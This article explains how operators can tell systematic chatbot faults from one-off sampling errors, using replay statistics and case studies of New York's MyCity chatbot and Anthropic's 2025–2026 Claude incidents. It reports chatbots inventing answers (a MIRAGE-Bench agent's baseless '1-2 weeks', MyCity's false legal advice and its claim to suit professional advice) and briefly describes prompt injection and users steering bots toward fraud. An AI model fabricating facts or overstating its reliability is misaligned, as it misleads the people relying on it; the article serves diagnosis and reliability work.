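# Telling systematic faults from one-off errors in customer chatbots, and detecting their use for unintended purposes

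## What counts as a systematic fault, a one-off error and an unintended use

A customer chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers, or the users of a public service, in ordinary written language. Shops, airlines, banks and city governments use them to answer questions about orders, fares and rules. Some can also change a booking, issue a refund or reset a password. Most recent ones generate their answers with a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time.

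The operator of a customer chatbot is the organisation that offers it to its customers. The developer is whoever built the chatbot or its model and decided what it is for. Sometimes one company is both, but many operators rent a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a customer gets a wrong answer, the operator needs to know whether the next customer will get it too. When somebody gets a parcel firm's assistant to write a school essay, the operator needs to know whether this is an isolated case or something hundreds of people are doing. It has to answer both questions from the same records, and it can't do so until terms like "glitch" and "misuse" have definite meanings.

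### The parts of a chatbot

Suppose a customer of an online furniture shop types "Can I still send back my sofa?" The shop's software may first run the message through a filter that looks for abuse, or through a scope filter, which checks whether the message concerns anything the chatbot is for. The software then searches the shop's own pages for passages about returns (retrieval). Next it combines the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the earlier turns of the session and the new message into one text. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's messages. A session is one continuous conversation between a user and the chatbot. A server runs the model on the combined text to produce a reply. If the shop has connected tools, the reply may be a request to look up an order or issue a refund. The software carries out the request,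 adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A last filter may check the wording before the customer sees it.

The model is therefore only one possible source of a fault. An outdated page, a badly worded sentence in the system prompt, an over-strict filter, a tool that fetches the wrong order or a server with faulty software can each cause bad answers even when the model works as it should. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the parts into guardrails, orchestration (the software that assembles the text and calls the model) and the surrounding application, and proposes tests for each layer. Zhou also notes that the chatbot's behaviour can change when the supplier releases a new model version or somebody edits the prompt or the documents, even if nobody has touched the operator's own code, which makes diagnosis harder.

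### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes temperature, the setting that controls this choice. When temperature is above zero, the software chooses at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen. At zero, it should in theory always choose the most probable token.

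In practice, a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a company post of September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of an open model at this setting, all with the same request to tell about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A busy server and a quiet one therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same question. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a speed test this method took 42 seconds for work that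 normally took 26.

Differences of that size matter only when no token is clearly the most probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several kinds of hardware and found that they vary significantly between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all near 0 or 1. A chatbot's answers should therefore vary little when it copies a phone number from a page in its context, but may vary a good deal when it has to choose between two readings of an ambiguous returns rule.

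Customers also add variation by wording the same question differently. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran two small models repeatedly and counted the distinct outputs. For gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero, 24% of outputs were distinct with identical prompts and 57% with slightly reworded ones. At temperature 0.7, nearly every output was distinct. Two differently worded answers can both be right, so these figures measure how much the wording varies, not how often the answers are wrong.

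### Failure probability

To measure correctness, an operator needs each question's failure probability, which is the share of runs that produce a bad answer when the question is asked repeatedly under the same conditions. This means keeping the model version, system prompt, documents, software and settings the same.

A systematic fault is a cause in the model, instructions, data, software or servers that will keep producing bad answers under some identifiable condition until someone removes it. For example, the furniture shop used to give customers 60 days to return goods and now gives 30. Somebody wrote a new returns page and forgot to delete the old one. The software has the model turn each customer's question into search terms, which vary from run to run. In one run out of five, they bring up the old page and the model repeats the 60-day deadline, so the failure probability is 0.2. If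 1,000 customers ask in a week, about 200 of them read the wrong deadline, and this goes on until somebody deletes the old page. The fault is systematic even though four answers in five are correct. An employee who hears of a complaint and tries the question once will see the right deadline with probability 0.8, and may well close the case as "could not reproduce". The number of correct answers in a row needed to justify that note depends on how rare a failure the shop is willing to miss.

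A one-off error is a bad answer that arises from the randomness of text generation and that no identifiable condition makes likely to recur. For example, a customer asks when a lamp will arrive, and the chatbot answers "Tuesday" when the order record lists "Thursday". The model gave the correct day nearly all the probability, but random sampling picked the wrong one. A replay runs a logged question again with the same settings and context. In ten thousand replays of the lamp question, the mistake recurs twice, and no change of topic, phrasing, server or date makes it more common.

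The word "identifiable" matters because a systematic fault can look like bad luck when it is measured across all of the shop's traffic. Suppose a mistake appears in one of every 5,000 answers. If every instance comes from the 1% of customers who write in Portuguese, the failure probability among them is one in 50, and something is wrong with the Portuguese pages. A part of the traffic picked out by a shared property, such as language, is called a slice. Calling an error a one-off is always provisional, because dividing the traffic by another property may show that the error is systematic.

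Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. They propose measuring consistency by running each task several times, taking its success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. If a chatbot always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, every p is 0 or 1 and its score is 1. If another chatbot has an even chance of answering each question correctly, every p is 0.5 and its score is 0. Both are right in half of all runs, but the operator can list which questions to fix only for the first.

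Real systems mostly sit between those extremes. Since *τ-bench* (2024), a test built on customer-service tasks, researchers have measured how often a system succeeds on every one of several runs, as well as its average success rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 runs of each task per model. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run success rate, 66.50%, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 47.53% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks and every time on 10.93%. It therefore had mixed results on nearly four in five tasks, and a single rerun of such a task is weak evidence whether it succeeds or fails.

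None of this measures harm. If the furniture chatbot can issue refunds, a random error in placing the decimal point could give a customer €4,000 instead of €40. The error may never happen again, but the money is still gone. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the most severe violations count as 1. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in one task out of a hundred scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, which looks excellent. For this reason they keep safety out of their overall average and treat it as a hard limit. An operator likewise has to decide separately whether an answer will recur and what to do for the person who received it.

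### Random and systematic failure in older engineering

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics and software, makes a similar distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times as components degrade, such as when a relay sticks or a capacitor dries out. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture, operating procedures or documentation, and only a change there removes it. Engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures fairly well, but not the rate of systematic ones, so the standard relies on disciplined design and testing to prevent systematic failures. Software does not wear out, and the standard treats its failures as systematic.

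In their 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing, Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service that reaches the user is incorrect. In the furniture shop, the old page is the fault, the stale passage in the assembled text is the error, and the wrong deadline on the customer's screen is the failure. In everyday speech the failure is also called an error, and "one-off error" is used in that sense. To account for problems that come and go, the researchers call a fault solid if engineers can trigger it reproducibly and elusive if they cannot.

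Rabanser and colleagues cite both works as precedents for judging AI agents, but neither fully fits a language model. In IEC 61508, a random failure means that a component has degraded. Nothing degrades when random sampling produces "Tuesday", because the developer included the sampling on purpose. Taken literally, the standard would class every bad answer as systematic, even those that nobody could trace to a condition, and the term would no longer be useful. Yet an operator can estimate the rate of one-off errors by repetition, as the standard does for relays but not for software.

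The 2004 taxonomy assumes that somebody can say what correct service is. Zhou observes that machine learning upsets two assumptions of ordinary software testing, that behaviour is deterministic and that the tester knows the right output. A programmer can usually find the faulty line of code, but engineers can seldom say which of a language model's billions of numerical weights hold a wrong fact. A workable definition for chatbots therefore has to rely on the condition under which bad answers recur. An operator who knows that condition can correct a document, add an instruction or block a topic without locating the cause inside the model.

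### Bias and variance

Statisticians also split error into bias, the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of single answers around that average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to language models, with total error equal to bias squared plus variance, and calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". Classical studies measure variance by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and in most experiments collected at least 30 answers per question. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

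The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question and found that runs with longer reasoning than the median were less consistent than shorter ones, at similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. A critic's post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that the experiments do not settle the conclusion drawn from them. That dispute is about how very capable future systems will fail. For a support bot, it is enough to know the more modest finding that long tasks with many steps tend to fail in inconsistent ways.

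A systematic fault can produce errors that are mostly variance, so bias and variance don't correspond to systematic faults and one-off errors. If a bad answer scores 1 and a good one 0, a question with failure probability p has a total error of p, made up of p² for bias squared and p(1 − p) for variance. In the furniture shop example, p = 0.2 gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so variance accounts for 80% of the error even though a single stale page causes all of it. A high variance share means that the answers differ from run to run, which can happen even when deleting one page would remove the cause. The share also doesn't measure the amount of error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001, so its error is almost all variance, or "incoherence", but is very small.

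The split between bias and variance predicts which errors repetition can reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the furniture shop ran each returns question five times and displayed only the majority answer, wrong deadlines would drop from 20% to about 6%, assuming the runs are independent. But the old page would still be in the index, and with fewer complaints, the shop would be less likely to find it. Averaging also doesn't work for a bot that takes actions such as paying refunds, because it can't average a refund it has already paid.

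### Intended use and steering

A chatbot's intended use is the set of tasks that its developer or operator built and announced it for. The announcement matters because the model itself is not limited to those tasks. A model that a shop uses to answer questions about returns can still translate, write code and summarise philosophy. Zhou describes an assistant in clinical research software that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, giving one could breach regulations or professional norms even if the diagnosis is right, so an answer can be correct and still fall outside the intended use.

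Steering is when a user gets a chatbot to serve a purpose outside its intended use. The definition leaves out motive because a transcript rarely reveals it, but the sensible response depends on motive. A curious user asks the returns assistant for a poem, posts the screenshot and leaves, which uses a few tokens and perhaps embarrasses the operator. Somebody who wants free computing comes back every day with homework or code, possibly through a script, and the operator pays for all of it. A fraudster wants something valuable that the chatbot can give access to, such as a discount, a refund or another person's account, and one success may cost more than a year of requests for poems.

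Customers may also ask reasonable questions that the designers did not plan for, such as whether a sofa will fit through a 70-centimetre door. Such a question is outside the chatbot's intended use, but it is not misuse. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for agents that make things up, includes queries that suit the conversation but lie beyond the agent's task. In one, an assistant has to get a colleague's approval to delete some code repositories. The colleague asks something the task did not cover, and the assistant replies "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in its context. If a shop's chatbot invents door clearances in the same way, the fault is systematic, since later customers who ask are likely to get an invented answer too. The shop should add the measurements or have the chatbot pass the question to a person. A filter tuned only to catch off-topic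 messages might wrongly treat the customer as an abuser.

News reports blur these cases. "Prompt injection" strictly means text that makes a model follow instructions from a source the operator meant it to treat only as data, such as a command hidden in a web page the chatbot retrieves. Journalists also use the term for any user who persuades a chatbot to abandon its role. "Capability leak" emphasizes that users can reach a general model through a narrow product, and "token freeloading" emphasizes who pays. Journalists may apply all three labels when a stranger gets a returns assistant to write a Python program, but the operator still does not know whether this happened on a single evening or accounts for a thousand requests a day.

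### The records, and what ordinary monitoring misses

Operators differ in what they keep. A reasonably complete set looks like this:

| Record | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Messages and answers of each session, with times | Finding other customers who got the same answer; seeing what people ask for |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, documents, software and server behind each answer | Checking whether bad answers began with a change or keep to one server |
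| Retrieved passages | The text the search placed before the model | Tracing a wrong answer to a stale page |
| Token counts | Length of each input and output | Spotting long outputs and heavy users |
| Tool calls | Look-ups, refunds and account changes, with results | Establishing what happened outside the chat |
| Feedback | Ratings, requests for a human, abandoned sessions | Choosing where to read first |
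| Complaints | Letters, calls, public posts, press enquiries | Learning of harm that customers noticed |

Zhang and colleagues reproduce failures by freezing everything in the agent's context just before the critical step and having the model generate that step again. An operator can do the same only if the logs preserve the system prompt, retrieved passages, tool results and settings as well as the transcript. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal for testing agents in finance, recommends that test reports cover how complete each run's record is, which failures recur, and how frequent and severe errors are.

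Feedback and complaints can also miss errors. A customer who reads a confident, polite answer that wrongly gives them 60 days to return a sofa has no reason to complain until the shop refuses to take it back.

Conventional monitoring has the same problem. Splunk's *LLM Monitoring*, a guide from a seller of monitoring software, lists computing cost per token, response time, throughput and error rate among the measures to watch. It defines error rate as the percentage of incorrect or failed outputs. A failed request produces an error code automatically, but an incorrect answer is counted only after a person or another program has judged it. CaitlinHalla, in *Monitoring AI Agents with Splunk Observability Cloud*, gives a mild example in which a user of a travel app asks for three concise hotel options in Barcelona and gets a long, padded reply. The request succeeds with no server error or delay,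 so the usual dashboards show no problem, just as they would if a chatbot gave a customer the wrong returns deadline.

Logs of actions are more informative, but they don't reveal every failure. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the records, so neither the final message nor the tool calls were a good guide to whether the agent had done the job. They had to check the final state of the database against what each task required. A chatbot that only talks has no database to check, so a person or another language model, known as a model judge, has to grade its answers.

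## New York's MyCity chatbot: asking the same question again

In October 2023, New York City put the MyCity chatbot on its website for people who run a business there or want to start one. In its announcement, the City of New York (2023) promised them "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The city's Office of Technology and Innovation developed the chatbot on Microsoft's Azure AI service and operated it. The chatbot's intended uses included helping business owners follow city rules and avoid fines.

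Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot on those rules. Its answers, published in The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), were that a restaurant could refuse cash, that an employer could take workers' tips, and that no regulation required a boss to tell staff about schedule changes. All three answers were wrong. Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, then tried it herself and was told that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that residential rents had no limit.

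The reporters also asked whether buildings had to accept Section 8 vouchers, government payments towards a tenant's rent. In New York, landlords may not turn tenants away because of where their income comes from, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot answered that landlords could refuse the vouchers. A reporter once got the right answer, but The Markup reports that when ten staff members separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. Quartz, a business news site, got a correct answer to a similar question about "rental assistance", but its question about tips got much the same wrong answer as The Markup's.

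### What ten wrong answers out of ten prove

If the chatbot answers the voucher question wrongly with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is p¹⁰. That is about 0.1% for p = 0.5, 2.5% for p = 0.69 and 35% for p = 0.9.

A confidence interval turns such a count into a range for the failure probability p. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval excludes any p so low that a count this high would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and any p so high that a count this low would be equally rare. When all ten answers are wrong, the lower limit is the solution to p¹⁰ = 0.025, so the interval runs from about 69% to 100%.

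The reporter's one correct answer fits this result. Even if the chatbot answered the question wrongly nine times in ten, anyone who kept asking would eventually get a right answer. Counting that answer as an eleventh run would lower the limit to about 59%. But it shouldn't be counted, because it was picked out for being different and The Markup doesn't report how often its reporters had asked before.

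The calculation assumes that no run affects another. Asking the question ten times in one session would break this assumption, because the model reads its earlier answers and may repeat them. Ten people on ten computers avoid that problem, but their replies could still come from a cache, a store of recent answers that some software reuses for identical questions to save money. All ten replies could then be copies of one run, and one wrong answer out of one only puts the failure probability above 2.5%. Copies match word for word, so a tester can usually spot them.

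How the tester chose the question also matters. People replay a question because it has already failed, so the original failure must stay out of the count. If a tester replays a hundred different questions ten times each, and each question fails half the time, there is a 9% chance that at least one will fail all ten times.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, which the reporters soon had reason to doubt. A tenant lawyer had asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord didn't make repairs, and it had firmly said no. Reporters then asked the same question twice, word for word, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*. Both answers were drastically different from the lawyer's, and one included a remark about being "an AI language model" that the reporters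 had never seen before. They suspected that the city was changing the chatbot at the time. Runs from before and after a change belong in separate counts, as do runs on different servers or software versions if a fault affects only some of them.

### When the failure does not come back

Even if all ten members of staff had got the right answer, the chatbot could still have had a fault that appears in one run in four. Ten runs would miss such a fault 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), which is slightly too often to rule it out at the usual 95% level. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears with probability p in each run, a tester needs enough runs n that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

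| Failure probability | Chance that ten runs all look fine | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 2,995 |

The furniture shop whose old returns page comes up in one run out of five would need 14 correct answers in a row before it could reasonably write "could not reproduce". For a fault that appears in 1% of runs, it would need 299. After n runs without a failure, the failure probability is probably below 3/n. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same figures.

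How far down the table an operator should go depends on how many people ask the question and how much a wrong answer could harm them. If a thousand people a year ask about vouchers, a 1% fault misinforms ten of them. That may be tolerable for opening hours, but harder to accept when the answer leads a landlord to discriminate illegally. Running a question 299 times costs little. Grading the answers takes longer, although a program can sort most replies to a yes-or-no question.

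### The ten-replay rule of thumb

Engineers often use a quicker test. *Debugging AI at 3am*, a tianpan.co blog post on handling chatbot incidents, recommends running a failing input ten times. The failure is systematic if all ten answers are bad, and should be treated as variance if roughly half are.

The second half of this rule is sound, but the first half can mislead. If a question gets bad answers half the time, the chatbot has a systematic fault. When five out of ten answers are bad, the failure probability is somewhere between 19% and 81%, and even at 19%, nearly one in five customers who ask the question get a bad answer. The condition that makes the failure likely is also easy to identify, because it is the question itself.

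Requiring all ten answers to be bad would miss most faults. The furniture shop's old page would produce ten wrong deadlines in only about one of every ten million sets of ten answers. Even a fault that spoils nine answers out of ten would spoil all ten only 35% of the time.

A one-off error rarely recurs under replay. The lamp delivery date was wrong twice in ten thousand runs, so the chance of it being wrong at least once in ten runs is 0.2%. A single recurrence in ten fresh replays is therefore good evidence of a systematic fault, and the next step is to find the condition that causes it. If the error does not recur, the table shows which faults the ten runs could have missed.

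Mixed results help in choosing a repair because they show that the system can reach the right answer, so a lower temperature or better retrieval may be enough. If all ten answers are bad, that suggests the right information never reaches the model, or that something else in the text overrides it. But labelling mixed results "variance" without making a repair doesn't help customers, who will still get some bad answers.

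### Rewording the question and asking related ones

Replaying a question measures how likely the chatbot is to fail on that one wording. A landlord might also write "can I say no to Section 8?" or ask in Spanish, and the chatbot can retrieve different passages and give different answers for each version. The next step is to reword the question several ways, then ask related questions, repeating each one.

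If the chatbot answers wrongly only when asked in the original wording, the fault is probably in how the software matches that phrase to the documents. If it gets every rewording wrong but answers questions about deposits and repairs correctly, one fact is missing or wrong. If it gets those related questions wrong too, the fault extends across the topic, and correcting only the voucher answer won't fix the others.

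In New York the fault clearly went beyond one phrase. The Markup got wrong answers whether the question was worded in terms of vouchers or rental assistance, and similar errors when its reporters asked in other languages. The chatbot also gave wrong answers to Black's questions about lockouts and rents, and to the questions about cash and tips, which have nothing to do with housing. Quartz got a correct answer about rental assistance, which suggests that the chance of a wrong answer varied with the wording or the day.

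In most of these errors, the chatbot denied that a rule existed. Its sources may have had gaps. The agency later described the original material as guides to opening and running small businesses, with information on taxes, registration, licences and training. If the model was given no passage about vouchers, it may have assumed that no rule applied. The minimum wage error looks like a different fault. Allen's Reuters report of April 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, found that the chatbot still gave the wage as $15 an hour after it had risen to $16 that year, which points to an out-of-date page or old training data. Microsoft and City Hall did not answer Allen's questions about the cause. Logs of the retrieved passages would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

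### The city's defence and a narrower scope

On 2 April 2024 Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He argued that new technology has to go into the real world "to iron out the kinks". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that she said had also made bad mistakes in its early days but had since been "almost perfected".

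The city changed the page to call the chatbot a beta product and warn visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes.

Other journalists kept testing the chatbot that week. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported that its answers now permitted firing a worker who complains about sexual harassment, and serving cheese with rat bites as long as customers were informed. Two days later, according to Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024), it gave corrected answers to some of The Markup's questions but was still wrong about cash and the minimum wage. It also gave the magazine's staff a wrong answer about a credit card surcharge rule that had taken effect in February.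 We would expect this pattern if staff were correcting published answers one at a time.

Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* (2024) reports that by 11 April the voucher answer had changed, and the chatbot now replied that it didn't know whether landlords had to accept vouchers. Deputy mayor Fabien Levy had pointed out that the chatbot was only for business questions, though letting flats is a business. The property site's staff also tried 13 questions from renters, each in a new window, and the chatbot had no information on any of them. They counted two correct answers to ten more general questions about landlords' duties. One answer was partly wrong, giving the minimum night temperature as 55 degrees when the law requires 62.

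For a landlord, "I don't know" is much safer than "no" because it sends them to look elsewhere. But it doesn't answer the question, and an operator that counts only false statements would see the failure rate fall from ten in ten to zero and conclude that the fault was fixed. Operators that replay questions should therefore count wrong answers and refusals separately.

### The Comptroller's audit

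The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* on 30 December 2025. Most of it concerns the wider MyCity portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million, but the auditors also tested the chatbot. Since March 2025 the chatbot had drawn on material from 311, the city's general information service. The auditors asked it ordinary questions about government procedures, repeated questions that journalists had found it answered incorrectly, and tried inappropriate requests and other languages.

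The auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish out five feet from its property line, and the chatbot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. A question about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old" failed, while "for 5 year old kid" worked. Whether they wrote "NYC" or "nyc" also changed the result. The auditors worried that people with learning disabilities or limited English would suffer most.

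One refusal and one answer prove that the chatbot was inconsistent, but two runs are too few to estimate how often it fails with any precision. The 95% confidence interval for one failure in two runs is about 1% to 99%. The summer camp comparison is also weak because the auditors describe only one answer to each wording. If both wordings failed half the time, the first would fail and the second succeed in a quarter of such pairs, even though word order had no effect.

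Repeating each wording four times would have been a much better test. Suppose all four runs of one wording failed and all four runs of the other succeeded. Four failures can fall among eight runs in 70 ways, all equally likely if the wording made no difference. Only two of those ways put every failure under one wording, so chance alone would produce such a split less than 3% of the time.

The agency's own records contained more failures. In a weekly report, its staff analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23, including who the current mayor was and how to apply for childcare. Visitors asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively.

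In a reply that the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, the agency claimed that the chatbot was 95–99% accurate and accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". It put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, whereas the auditors put it at 71%. Both figures appear to rest on the same 50 negative ratings, which the auditors divided by the total of 70 ratings and the agency apparently divided by all the questions asked. Neither figure estimates the share of bad answers, because few people rate answers and those who believe a false one won't mark it down. Grading a random sample of the logged answers would have given a usable estimate.

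The auditors also objected to the 95% accuracy figure, because the agency had divided by the number of questions recorded in its log, which was smaller than the number asked. Using all the questions asked, the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. On 2,200 questions, 95% accuracy would mean about 110 bad answers, and 84.8% would mean about 330.

The agency had a point about proportion, since the auditors acknowledged that they could not generalize their results to all of the chatbot's answers, and they did not publish how many questions they had asked. But a chatbot can be 95% accurate overall and still get a voucher question wrong every time, provided that such questions make up less than 5% of its traffic. When the auditors found a question that the chatbot first refused and then answered, the useful response was to ask it a hundred times and publish how often the chatbot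 refused and how often it answered.

### Whether use cured the errors

Adams's argument was partly right. Users do ask questions that no designer anticipated, and the city corrected some answers within a week of The Markup's article. The chatbot may also have been giving illegal advice less often by 2025, since the auditors' published examples from that year are mostly refusals and inconsistencies. But the auditors did not itemise the results for the questions from the press, so it is unclear whether the voucher answer had changed.

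But use only reveals faults, and somebody then has to find the cause, remove it and check that the failure has gone. Two years after the launch, the chatbot was still refusing questions about business licences and rubbish collection, which it was meant to answer. Some of these refusals may have come from the attempt to narrow its scope, since it treated the questions as if they were not about government.

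By then the agency's explanation had changed too. It told the auditors that generative AI could give inconsistent answers to exactly the same question "despite best efforts", and that it had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing. If the inconsistency was inherent to the technology, more use would not fix it.

The agency reviewed the chatbot's responses every week. A reviewer who reads each logged answer once can catch a false statement, but can't tell whether the next person to ask the same question will get a different answer. According to the auditors, the weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, although elsewhere they list "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" among the problems in the July and August reports. The agency could have tested for inconsistency by keeping a fixed list of questions the chatbot had previously failed, and asking each one ten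 times after every change to the chatbot or its documents. A list of fifty questions would take 500 runs.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the experiment to save money. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference on 28 January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to Vice's *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team suggested the cut after seeing the press coverage. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down.

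## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults that reached only part of the traffic

The New York chatbot answered the voucher question wrongly for nearly everyone who asked, so ten people asking it separately could expose the fault. Other faults depend on something the user never sees, such as which server handles a message. Two customers can then type the same words and get different answers, one good and one bad, and the customer who got the bad one may get a good one by asking again. Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, has published unusually full accounts of such faults. Many companies run their own chatbots on Claude through its API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a programming tool in which the model reads and edits files and runs commands.

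### Three server faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users started to complain of worse answers, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the causes were three separate faults in the software and servers that run the model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the software that distributes requests started sending some ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share grew after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. It reached Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and Amazon's by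 18 September.

The share of requests understates how many people the fault affected. About 30% of the Claude Code users who sent requests in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at a steady misrouting rate of 0.8%, with every request routed independently, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one misrouting (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The routing was also "sticky", so the server that handled one request would probably handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore got a long run of bad answers while most saw nothing wrong.

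The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Answers to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters mid-text, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. It did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

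The third fault was harder to diagnose. Before Claude picks its next token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates, and on TPU chips it used a fast approximate method to find them. On 26 August engineers rewrote this code and removed a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without it, the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token.

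This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The symptoms also changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. An engineer who replayed a logged question on a test machine with little traffic might have seen 299 good answers in a row and still missed a systematic fault.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler error in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. They then switched to an exact but slightly slower method of finding the candidates.

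### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next round of complaints were about Claude Code, and the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

Claude Code lets users set how much effort the model puts into reasoning. More effort generally gives better results but takes longer. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users left it on medium. On 7 April the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

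The second change involved sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session for later turns. Anthropic's servers also store the processed text of a recent session, which makes the next turn cheaper and faster, but after an idle hour the stored copy is gone and the servers have to process everything again. On 26 March Anthropic released software that was supposed to shorten such a session once, by removing old reasoning when the user came back. A bug made it remove reasoning again on every later turn. The model carried on without the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The servers also couldn't reuse the stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

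The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

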